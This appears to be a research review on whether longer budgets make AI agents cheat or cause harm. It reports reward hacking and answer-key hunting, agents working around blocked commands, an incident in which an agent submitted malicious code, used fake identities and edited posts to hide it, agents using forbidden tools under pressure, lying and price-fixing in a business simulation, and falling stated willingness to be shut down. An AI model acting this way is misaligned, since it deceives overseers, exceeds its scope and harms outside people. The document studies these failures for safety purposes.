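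Failure could therefore raise the chance of cheating at each step, as well as adding more steps. But this effect would depend on how often an agent fails, not on how many tokens it uses, so it would not make an agent that progresses steadily for 10,000 steps more likely to cheat. Anthropic also found that the patterns mostly reflect what is relevant to the text the model is currently writing, rather than a lasting mood. The effect of earlier failures might therefore fade once the agent moves on to something it can do.

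The "desperate" pattern also became active during a long coding session when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. The Transmitter reports that the model then decided to work efficiently on the remaining tasks. The same pattern can therefore lead to useful behavior when an honest way forward exists. The session also suggests that a larger budget might remove one source of pressure to cheat, but a single session is too little evidence to rely on.

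Extra submissions had only a small effect in ImpossibleBench, which is surprising if failure makes cheating more likely. The agents most affected by failure may have run the tests themselves and cheated before their first submission. The agents that reached a second or third submission would then be those least inclined to cheat. To test this, experimenters could record every failed test run and, as in the study of broken search tools, compare agents at the same step that had failed different numbers of times.

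Evidence from 2026 suggests that cheating remains common in newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's exploit rates as 37.5% on impossible coding problems and 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking, compared with 45% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that METR found Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but concluded that their methods are becoming more sophisticated.

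Rogero also describes agents that respond to a blocked exploit by looking for another. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for accessing GitHub, a code-sharing site, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and searched for the answer key. Anthropic documented 16 failed and two successful attempts to recover the key. A larger budget could increase the exploit rate by giving an agent that is already trying to cheat more time to find a method that works.

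## Do longer runs bring more risky actions?

Longer runs probably bring more risky actions, but hardly anyone has tested this directly by running one agent on the same tasks at several step limits and counting its unauthorized or destructive acts. Most studies used a single limit, or measured errors and stated beliefs instead of harmful acts. They suggest extra steps give an agent more opportunities to do harm and more time to get past obstacles. There is less evidence that an agent becomes more willing to do harm at each step, and much of it comes from models released in 2024.

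### A real attack with no stated budget

In late July 2026, an agent built on Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of UK AISI's hacking tests. Its task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had given it internet access so that it could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

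AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. The tenth was one of 35 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs.

AISI names persistence as one cause of the misbehavior, since the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it misbehaved in other runs where its instructions were correct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for AISI, reproduces the agent's standing instructions, which told it not to give up if its first approach failed.

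The attack shows what a persistent agent can do, but it isn't evidence about the effect of the agent's budget. These details may make the budget look too large, but neither AISI's account nor the follow-up gives the token or time limit, or compares longer runs with shorter ones. AISI had allowed other models up to 100 million tokens on an earlier simulated network, but its limit in July may have been different.

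### When the turn limit interrupts an attack

AISI then built a simulation of the situation in which a second language model stands in for the network and the internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios with a limit of 200 turns. Most begin with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the agent starts as if already far into a long run. The researchers recorded how far each agent went through five stages: investigating an outside software project, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering malicious code.

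GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29% of runs. Many of its attacks stalled at the third stage, while the agent was still failing a simulated CAPTCHA or trying to get an email account. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on what longer runs would produce. This is the most direct evidence that a run limit can prevent a harmful act, because some agents had already started an attack when the limit stopped them.

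Järviniemi and colleagues used the same kind of test on eight models and examined why agents held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
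| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

An agent's reasons for stopping are more useful than its rate of risky actions for predicting what it would do with a larger budget. An agent that stops because an attack is out of scope should still stop with ten times as many turns, but one that stops because it can't open an account may eventually find a way. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its low rate could be more likely than Opus 5.5's to rise with a larger budget. These reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, and many runs contained both kinds.

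Opus 4.8's low rate is also doubtful. In 153 of its 200 runs, its long reasoning filled the one-million-token context window before it reached the turn limit. The researchers had not enabled the summaries that would have let it continue. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a reviewer in only 6%, a wider gap than in other models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the model would have gone further in longer runs.

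Agents got different numbers of turns under the same 200-turn limit because the limit applied to the model running the simulation, which sometimes went back to correct its own mistakes. In runs that used the whole limit, Mythos 5 typically had 196 turns and GPT-6 Astra had 146. Mythos 5's extra turns could explain part of the difference between their attack rates, though probably not much of it.

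Attacks with several stages also make it harder to tell whether the rate of harm per step rises during a run. The formula for repeated opportunities assumes that an agent could do harm at any step, but in these attacks it has to clear obstacles first. Suppose an attack has two obstacles in a row, and an agent has a 1% chance per turn of clearing the one in front of it. It will complete the attack in about 9% of 50-turn runs, 26% of 100-turn runs and 60% of 200-turn runs. A constant rate of harm per step that matches the 50-turn runs would predict only 17% and 31% for the longer ones. The agent would therefore appear to grow more dangerous during a run, even though its chance of clearing each obstacle stayed the same. To detect a real change, an experimenter would have to compare agents at the same stage of an attack and count how often they try again after a failure.

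Longer unattended runs may also add risk by giving an agent more chances to ask for permission and treat the scaffold's automatic reply as approval. Whenever an agent asked a question in these simulations, it received Inspect's standard reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In the 10 scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to misbehave, it asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It treated the automatic reply as permission in 44% of them, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked permission.

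Clearer instructions reduced risky actions under the same turn limit. When Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to scenarios from this subset, unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

These rates may not carry over to real systems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. The recent Claude models may instead have behaved well because they often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, so its 60% rate is harder to dismiss.

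### Changes during a run

Järviniemi and colleagues also went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person or had no connection with the test, then had simulated copies of the agent continue for up to 50 turns. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that continuing was out of scope and would harm real people. But even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

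In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. New information doesn't explain this. Another model reviewed the tool results and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications as the attack went on. For example, it often cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, which are just as likely to appear in a project run by a human.

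Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it complete its task. This is good evidence that an agent's stated beliefs can get worse during a run, but not that the rate of harm rises, because Mythos 5 attacked in every one of these runs and so the rate could not rise. The runs with an explicit prohibition would be a better starting point, since most agents in them held back at first and an experimenter could see whether they broke the prohibition later.

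Older studies did find that agents' behavior changed over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job, then exposed them to competing goals (*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*). All the models drifted from the original goal to some degree. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the context got longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in the text, and this tendency correlated with drift.

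That finding suggests one explanation for Mythos 5's answers. After dozens of turns, its context contained a long record of its own attack, and a model that continues patterns would tend to give answers that fit that record. Motivated reasoning would produce much the same answers. Replacing the record with a neutral one of equal length would help distinguish the two explanations.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found behavior closer to a maximizer's in *BioBlue*, which tested models from 2024 in simple simulations that required moderation. In one, the model had to keep several quantities near their targets, as a body does with temperature and food, and too much was as bad as too little. In another, it had to balance two goals that each brought diminishing returns. The models often did well for a while, then began to increase one quantity without limit and ignore the rest. They usually didn't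 recover after that, although some runs went well to the end.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone does not explain the models' behavior, since random confusion would not lead so regularly to maximizing a single goal. Their result is the best sign that models can become less moderate during a run even when the budget stays the same. But the models only chose amounts in a simple text simulation, with no tools and nobody to harm, and they may have been imitating earlier increases that worked rather than trying to maximize.

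Longer runs can be worse even if the chance of such a change stays the same at every step. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of switching to maximizing one goal, and never switches back. About 10% of runs will have switched by step 10, and 63% by step 100. The rate of bad actions per step therefore rises steeply, because the agent keeps acting on an earlier error. Restarting the agent from time to time should then help more than it would if the agent made isolated mistakes at a constant rate.

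### Months of running a business

In *Vending-Bench*, the best-known long simulation, agents operate a vending machine (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders goods from suppliers by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but a run can take 2,000 messages and more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a final worth of about $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476.

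Every model failed in some runs. Agents forgot orders or assumed that deliveries had arrived early, then began behaving strangely and rarely recovered. One Claude agent decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Another sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods it wrongly believed were missing. Such messages could do some damage if sent to real people, but they did not increase the agents' profits.

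Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so loss of early instructions is a poor explanation. The pattern resembles the lasting switch in *BioBlue*, with one early misunderstanding distorting everything that follows. Backlund and Petersson did not count harmful acts by position in the run, so it is unknown whether a first misunderstanding became more likely as the run went on.

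In February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than earlier models in a one-year version. The model lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it then chose not to pay, and agreed prices with competing agents. This misconduct served its goal, whereas the 2024 agents' misconduct got in the way of theirs. The prompt told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and the model sometimes indicated that it was in a simulation. Without shorter runs or a milder prompt for comparison, we can't tell how much the run's length contributed to the misconduct.

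### Steady pursuit or incoherence

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied the same question by giving models more time to reason and looking for tasks on which this made them worse. One set of questions tested whether models would accept being turned off. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressing willingness fell from 60% to 47%, while other models showed little or no such change. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about survival in short answers, but more often expressed a wish to continue being useful in longer ones.

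The questions were hypothetical and the model could not act, so a 13-point change in expressed preference is only weak evidence about what an agent would do. The result also concerns reasoning effort, not longer runs.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), many of the same researchers asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues ran each task many times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. For a numerical result, the average squared error is

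error = bias² + variance,

and a model's incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 120 every time has a squared error of 400, all of it bias, and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so its incoherence is 1.

Failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across tasks that included science questions, software bugs and safety questionnaires. This evidence suggests a long run that goes wrong is more likely to involve confusion, as with the vending-machine operator, than patient scheming. Most of the models were from 2025, and the effect of greater ability varied between experiments.

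Most of the variation in run length in the study came from the models themselves, which spend longer on problems that confuse them. When the researchers deliberately raised the reasoning setting, incoherence fell slightly. The study therefore does not show that raising a budget makes agents incoherent. An unusually long run may still be a warning sign, even if a higher limit is harmless.

An agent can also be incoherent across runs but very purposeful within one. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in July. If each run with such an action counts as 1 and each clean run as 0, with 0 being correct, the squared bias is about 0.04 and the variance about 0.17. Incoherence, the variance's share of their sum, is then 79%, so by this measure the misconduct was mostly inconsistent. Yet in the worst run, the agent used fake identities, edited posts and repeated messages to pursue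 a single end. The clean record of most other runs makes little difference to the people affected by that one.

### Runaway bills

Operators usually first notice a long run by its cost, and most of the documented cases look like faulty software. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to April 2026 in which agents spent more than their users intended. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 popular agent projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria: the 63 incidents, 28 cases where developers acknowledged a missing or broken spending control, 14 requests for new controls and 5 borderline cases.

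Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the confirmed incidents, by cause.

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see or track | 22 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No spending limit available | 12 |
| Work divided among several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media that used unexpectedly many tokens | 6 |

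Two people classified the entries independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.84 for the type of entry but only a moderate 0.44 for the causes, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

Most of the cases are mundane. One user of Anthropic's coding agent lost $235 in four days to a fault in how the software summarized long conversations. In another project, a component that monitored the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single request. The most expensive incident cost about $2,150. None of the categories is for agents that kept spending to get a better result.

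That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because people use issue trackers to report faulty software, and an agent that spent too much on doing excellent work might never appear there. An agent's own behavior can also start a retry loop, since Khan notes that some agents repeat a tool call until it succeeds. Such repetition still differs from the purposeful persistence of the July agent, which kept changing its approach after failures. Khan also chose projects partly because they had reported overruns, so the catalog shows that these faults recur but not how common they are.

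Longer runs make such faults more expensive, and a step limit is poor protection. In Khan's tests with a looping agent, limits on the number of calls let spending reach up to 1,395% of the intended dollar cap, because the cost per call varies widely. Agents that share a budget may also spend the same dollars twice if two of them check the remaining money before either has recorded its spending. Overspending occurred in all 30 of Khan's trials with an unprotected shared counter, and in none with a properly locked one. This overspending isn't evidence of the agents' intentions.

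### Coding agents left running for days

Developers who deliberately leave agents running describe drift and accidents more often than anything resembling an attack. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes 16 agents that worked for about two weeks at a cost of nearly $20,000. They wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents kept working largely because a simple loop in the scaffold started a new session whenever an agent finished its previous one. One agent accidentally shut down every command-line process on its machine, including its own loop. Carlini had isolated the agents in containers, so this destructive act ended only that agent's work.

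Cursor, which makes AI coding software, ran a large group of agents for close to a week to build a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that they wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused over long periods, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts. Both models had much the same freedom to continue, which suggests that length affects some models more than others. Cursor also had to restart its agents periodically to counter drift and tunnel vision.

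The RepoMirror team, which built a tool for copying software projects into other programming languages, left coding agents running in a loop overnight at a 2025 hackathon. After finishing the requested work, some agents went on to write extra tests or add features nobody had asked for. One recognized that it was stuck in an endless loop and shut itself down. The unrequested features are consistent with a maximizer, but the loop kept giving the agents the same prompt after they had finished, so they had little choice but to find more to do.

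These accounts come from people who mainly wanted to see what agents could build, and who have more reason to publish a working compiler than a failed experiment. None of them counted risky actions per hour or compared the first day with the last, though their logs could supply that comparison. Cursor's restarts would be especially useful, because if unauthorized actions became more frequent during each session and less frequent after each restart, that would suggest the accumulated context was the cause.

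## Can a tight budget cause misconduct?

A small budget can cause misconduct as well as prevent it. When an agent can't finish the work honestly within its budget, a shortcut may be the only way to submit anything. Raising the budget would then remove that reason to cheat. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the argument for it. Agents break more rules when messages warn them of deadlines and shortages, but other kinds of pressure have much the same effect. In one widely discussed case, extra work looked like sabotage because the time limit was short.

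Suppose an honest bug fix takes 40 steps, while code written only to pass the tests takes five. With a cap of three steps, the agent can't submit either. With a cap of 20, it can submit only the fake fix, and with a cap of 60, it can submit whichever it prefers. An agent that prefers the honest fix, but would rather submit a fake one than nothing, would cheat at 20 steps and behave well at 60 with the same preferences.

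Such an agent has to believe that it is short of budget. If it can't see the cap, it will start on the honest fix and the scaffold will cut it off. This cheating should therefore appear mainly when the agent has been told its budget or has guessed that one exists. Thaman's agent that cited time constraints when it invented its scores fits this pattern, and tighter limits may also have contributed to the higher exploit rates on that benchmark's hard tasks.

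### Deadlines, shortages and a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what 12 models do when the permitted way of completing a job keeps failing. Each of the 979 scenarios gives an agent a job in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", which covers acts such as copying itself or acquiring computing resources. The agent has two simulated tools that would complete the job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. In one cybersecurity scenario, the forbidden tool gets access to a system's logs by forcibly raising the agent's privileges.

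Every call to the safe tool returns an error and a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's request. The agent first gets up to 12 turns without pressure. If it hasn't used the forbidden tool by then, it receives a message that applies mild pressure and gets up to 12 more turns. This continues through 12 messages of increasing severity. Their senders range from automated systems to board members. If the agent gives up, it receives the next message.

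Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure. In the messages about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. In the messages about resources, the agent's processing power falls to under 1% and it ends up with one tool call left. The other four kinds are financial losses, offers of more power, threats to replace the agent, and signs that nobody is monitoring it. The table shows how often five of the models used the forbidden tool, and the average for all 12.

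| Model | No pressure | Time pressure | Resource pressure | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| All 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 46.3% |

Models used the forbidden tool much more often under every kind of pressure, and on average scarcity had no worse an effect than the other kinds. The main exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which used the tool noticeably more often under time and resource pressure than under the other four kinds. For most models, the results suggest a general weakness under pressure rather than a specific reaction to scarcity.

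The models understood the rules. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, average use under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

Even the time condition mixed time pressure with other factors. Its messages described a deadline, but also growing losses from delay, closer monitoring and, oddly, larger allocations of resources. The resource condition was closer to a token or step budget, but it also included unreliable data and poor communication links.

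A bigger problem is that the runs with pressure were much longer. An agent had at most 12 turns to misbehave before the first pressure message and up to 156 by the end of the run, so some of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% would probably have occurred without pressure. The published breakdown by pressure level allows a rough check. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4% of scenarios before the first message, and in about 28% of the remaining scenarios between the first and second messages. For o3, the rate rose from about 2% to 4%. Overall, the rate rose for five of the 12 models, stayed about the same for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell for the other six.

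Zhao's work on mixtures of tasks suggests that a fall could come from differences between scenarios alone. A rise is harder to explain that way, so something made those five models more willing to use the tool. It could have been the pressure, the repeated failures of the safe tool or the request to continue. Runs of the same length with neutral messages would help separate these explanations.

The first and mildest message, which gave a deadline six months away, preceded 23% of all forbidden tool use on average, more than any later message. This counts against the idea that agents were responding to a shortage of time, although the agents most likely to give in were no longer being tested by the time the severe messages arrived.

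These scenarios can't show whether a larger budget would have prevented the misconduct. The scarcity existed only in the messages, and an agent told it had one call left could still make more. Since the safe tool always failed, no amount of time or computing power would have made the honest route work. A direct test of scarcity would use a safe tool that succeeds after, say, 30 calls and compare agents that have 10 calls with agents that have 50.

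### A deadline that looked like sabotage

In late November 2026, posts on X, one of which reached 1.2 million views, accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging research on AI. Xinya Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) tested a narrower question by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same tasks with different descriptions of how people would use the result. One group of agents received only the task. A second was also told that its code would become training data for a new model, and a third was told both this and that no human would review the code.

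The main task was to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, to replace part of an AI model's code. A kernel passed only if it compiled, gave the right answers on fresh inputs and ran faster than the original. In the first experiment, which had a 20-minute cutoff, 92% of kernels passed with the plain task and 69% with the full description. The full description led the agent to believe it was working unsupervised to help train a new model, so the lower pass rate looks very much like sabotage.

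The gap shrank when Du repeated the experiment on 36 other tasks. らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), a Japanese news report that quotes Du's page, gives the new difference as 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 25% to a rise of 11%. This interval is consistent with no effect and with an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

Du then gave the agents 60 minutes, and about nine in ten kernels now passed under every description, according to Zafar (2026) in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*. The study had grown to 855 sessions and included a fourth group, which was told that a staff engineer would check every line. Agents that expected no review took 25% longer and used 22% more turns than those given the plain task. Agents that expected the engineer's review took slightly less time than those given the plain task, though that difference could be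 due to chance.

A fixed deadline can turn a modest slowdown into a large difference in success rate. Five kernels that took 10, 13, 15, 17 and 19 minutes to write would all meet a 20-minute cutoff. If each took 25% longer, the last two would need about 21 and 24 minutes, and the pass rate would fall from 100% to 60% even though every kernel worked. With 60 minutes, all five would pass again. Du acknowledges that the 20-minute cutoff affected the groups unevenly, a point that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic also raised.

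Both chance and the cutoff could have contributed to the original gap. The larger run at 20 minutes suggests that the first result was partly a fluke. The 60-minute run used different sessions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap was due to chance and how much to the cutoff.

Du suggests that agents told they had no reviewer may have spent the extra time checking their own work, which would be sensible. Deliberate underperformance would more naturally show up as less work. An agent could also sabotage a project by working slowly, but only if it expected a deadline. The similar results at 60 minutes show no sign of a lasting drop in quality, though the tests could have missed subtle flaws.

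In a second task, where the deadline was far off, Claude Code had to find one planted bug in a script that trains a small language model. Finding it typically took about 90 seconds. In the original comparison, agents with the full description used 19% more turns but took no longer, and they found the same fix. Zafar reports that the agent repaired the bug in all 162 sessions. The task was too easy to reveal much about quality, but it shows that extra turns do no harm when there is plenty of time.

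Limits on computing resources can distort results in a similar way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the gap in TerminalBench scores between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups exceeded the few percentage points that often separate leading models. An evaluator who sees one agent fail more often than another should therefore check that the cap cut off both agents' runs equally before drawing conclusions about their motives.

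### Shortcuts near an imagined limit

An agent may also take shortcuts because it mistakes an adequate budget for a short one. In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked its own context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Kellogg (2025) notes in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that Cognition had to rebuild Devin around the new model, partly because the model summarized its work aggressively as it neared the end of the window.

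Cognition's researchers saw Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even when it had plenty (Fortune, 2025). The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise figures that were wrong (fischerafael, *The model that learned to worry*). The behavior went away after Cognition switched on a version with a one-million-token window.

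This comes closest to showing that lifting a cap can remove shortcuts. The model had been rushing even though it had space to spare, so the larger window probably worked by changing the model's estimate of how much space it had left, not by relieving a real shortage. An experimenter who recorded only token use would have missed this cause.

The account is still an anecdote from one company about one product, and it doesn't give the share of tasks affected before and after the change. Leaving work unfinished is also not misconduct unless the agent hides it. In Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, the same model responded to a shrinking token budget by working efficiently. Agents that disregard a stated budget, as Ramp's did, have no reason to take shortcuts because of it.

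It is unclear whether later Claude models still rush. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Cognition trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, which suggests that premature stopping is no longer a serious obstacle for Devin. But this is a customer story on Anthropic's own site, and an agent could work all night and still cut corners near the end of its context window. A proper test would give copies of a current model the same task and the same real window, tell some that they had little space left and others that they had plenty, and compare the shortcuts they took.

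### Why two budgets are not enough

If tight budgets cause some misconduct and long runs cause some too, total misconduct can fall and then rise as the cap goes up. Suppose 40% of tasks need more than 100 steps of honest work, but none needs more than 300. When the work doesn't fit within the cap, an agent that knows its budget takes a shortcut half the time. At every step, it also has a 0.0001 chance of doing something harmful for unrelated reasons. The table compares an agent that stops on its own after 300 steps with one that continues until it reaches the cap.

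| Cap | Misconduct, agent stops after 300 steps | Misconduct, agent continues to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 21% of runs | 21% of runs |
| 1,000 steps | 3% | 10% |
| 10,000 steps | 3% | 63% |

An experimenter who compared only the first two caps would conclude that a larger budget makes both agents safer, while one who compared only the last two would conclude that it makes one agent far more dangerous and doesn't affect the other. Each conclusion would be correct for the budgets compared but misleading as a general rule. The test needs at least three caps: one too small for the honest work, one comfortably large enough for it, and one far larger. The difference between the last two is better evidence about moderation, because the honest work fits within both and scarcity can't explain the agent's behavior.

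Experimenters can also separate the effect of the budget an agent is told it has from the effect of the budget it actually has. They could tell one group of agents that each has 50,000 tokens and another that each has 500,000, while the scaffold allows every agent 500,000. If the first group cheats more within the first 50,000 tokens, the stated figure must be the cause, because both groups have had the same opportunity to act. Telling both groups the same figure and changing only the enforced cap would measure the effect of longer runs.

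Lowering a cap is therefore not always the cautious choice for operators. In the example, cutting it from 1,000 steps to 100 doubles the misconduct of the agent that never stops on its own and multiplies that of the moderate agent by seven. A tight cap is less likely to cause this problem if the agent can submit partial work and say that it ran out of budget, because it then has an alternative to submitting a shortcut. In ImpossibleBench, the option to ask for human help gave agents a similar alternative and sharply reduced some agents' cheating.

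## When an agent stays moderate, where does that come from?

Raising an agent's cap doesn't reliably show whether its moderation is its own. An agent that stops early under a small cap and keeps working once the cap is gone may still have restraint of its own, since it may settle for "good enough" and sensibly raise that standard when it has more time. An agent that still stops early under a huge cap may have no such standard and may stop because further work isn't worth the resources it would use. Training makes the source of moderation harder to identify, because a limit that engineers impose during training can become a habit that persists after the limit is removed.

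### Standards that rise with the deadline

Taking the first satisfactory option requires far less computation than finding the best one, as Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). From experiments with two chess positions, Simon estimated that a player looking only for a clearly winning line could examine fewer than 100 of about 10²⁴ variations.

Simon calls the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options the aspiration level. He suggests that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A larger budget makes many targets easier to reach, so a satisficer could respond by aiming higher and working longer. If we looked only at its budget use, it would look like a maximizer that the old cap had limited.

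Simon also considers a person selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next day's. A seller who knows how likely each offer is should accept today's only if it beats what waiting would bring on average. Suppose one offer arrives each day, with any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 equally likely, and the seller must sell by a deadline. On the last day, the seller takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000. The day before, the seller should therefore refuse anything lower than $15,000. Repeating the calculation for each earlier day gives the following minimum acceptable offers.

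| Days left | Lowest offer worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 2 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $16,250 |
| 5 | about $17,400 |
| 10 | about $18,500 |

A seller with two days left accepts an offer of $16,000, while one with ten days left refuses it. Both want the highest price they can get, and each accepts the first offer above a minimum. An agent that works longer after learning that its budget has grown could be doing the same thing, so the longer run is not evidence that its earlier standard was fake. The example also shows that a maximizer can behave exactly like a satisficer at any one deadline. Simon doubts that real sellers know enough to calculate the right minimum, and expects them to start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

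### Stopping because more work costs too much

The converse inference fails for a different reason. An agent might score 50 points out of 100 on its first attempt at a task and close half of the remaining gap with each further attempt, so its score rises to 75, then 87.5 and so on. If it maximizes its score minus a penalty for each attempt, it tries again only when the gain exceeds the penalty.

| Price of an attempt (points) | Attempts made | Final score |
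|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 98.4 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 99.8 |
| 0 | No stopping point | Approaches 100 |

When each attempt deducts 10 points, the agent stops after three attempts whether its cap is 10 attempts or 10,000, so it would pass any test of moderation that only raised the cap. When the deduction falls to 1 point, the agent works twice as long, though its aims haven't changed. A satisficer with a fixed standard of 85 points would stop after three attempts whatever the deduction. Changing the deduction can therefore distinguish two agents that respond identically to a higher cap.

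A language model doesn't pay for its tokens, so their price can affect its behavior only through its instructions or training. Instructions may not be enough, since stating the limit and the price barely reduced the number of calls Claude Haiku 4.5 made in the test with a broken search tool.

Theorists disagree about how much the two agents differ. Simon mainly argues that real choosers generally don't know the costs of searching and so need simpler rules, though he grants that if an agent could measure payoff and search cost in the same units, we could speak of an "optimal degree of persistence". Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, see a smaller difference. They read Simon as saying that a mind with limited powers has to adapt to those limits, which makes it rational to accept the first good option. On that reading, a threshold is a less demanding substitute for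 weighing value against cost, and it may no longer suit the agent if costs change.

### A limit built into the program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), offer a more exact way of describing an agent that makes the best of its limits. Let *M* be a machine, *L*ₘ the set of programs it can run, *E* the environment in which it works, and *V* a measure of how well it does. A program *l*\* is bounded-optimal if

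*V*(*l*\*, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) for every program *l* in *L*ₘ.

In words, nothing else that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment.

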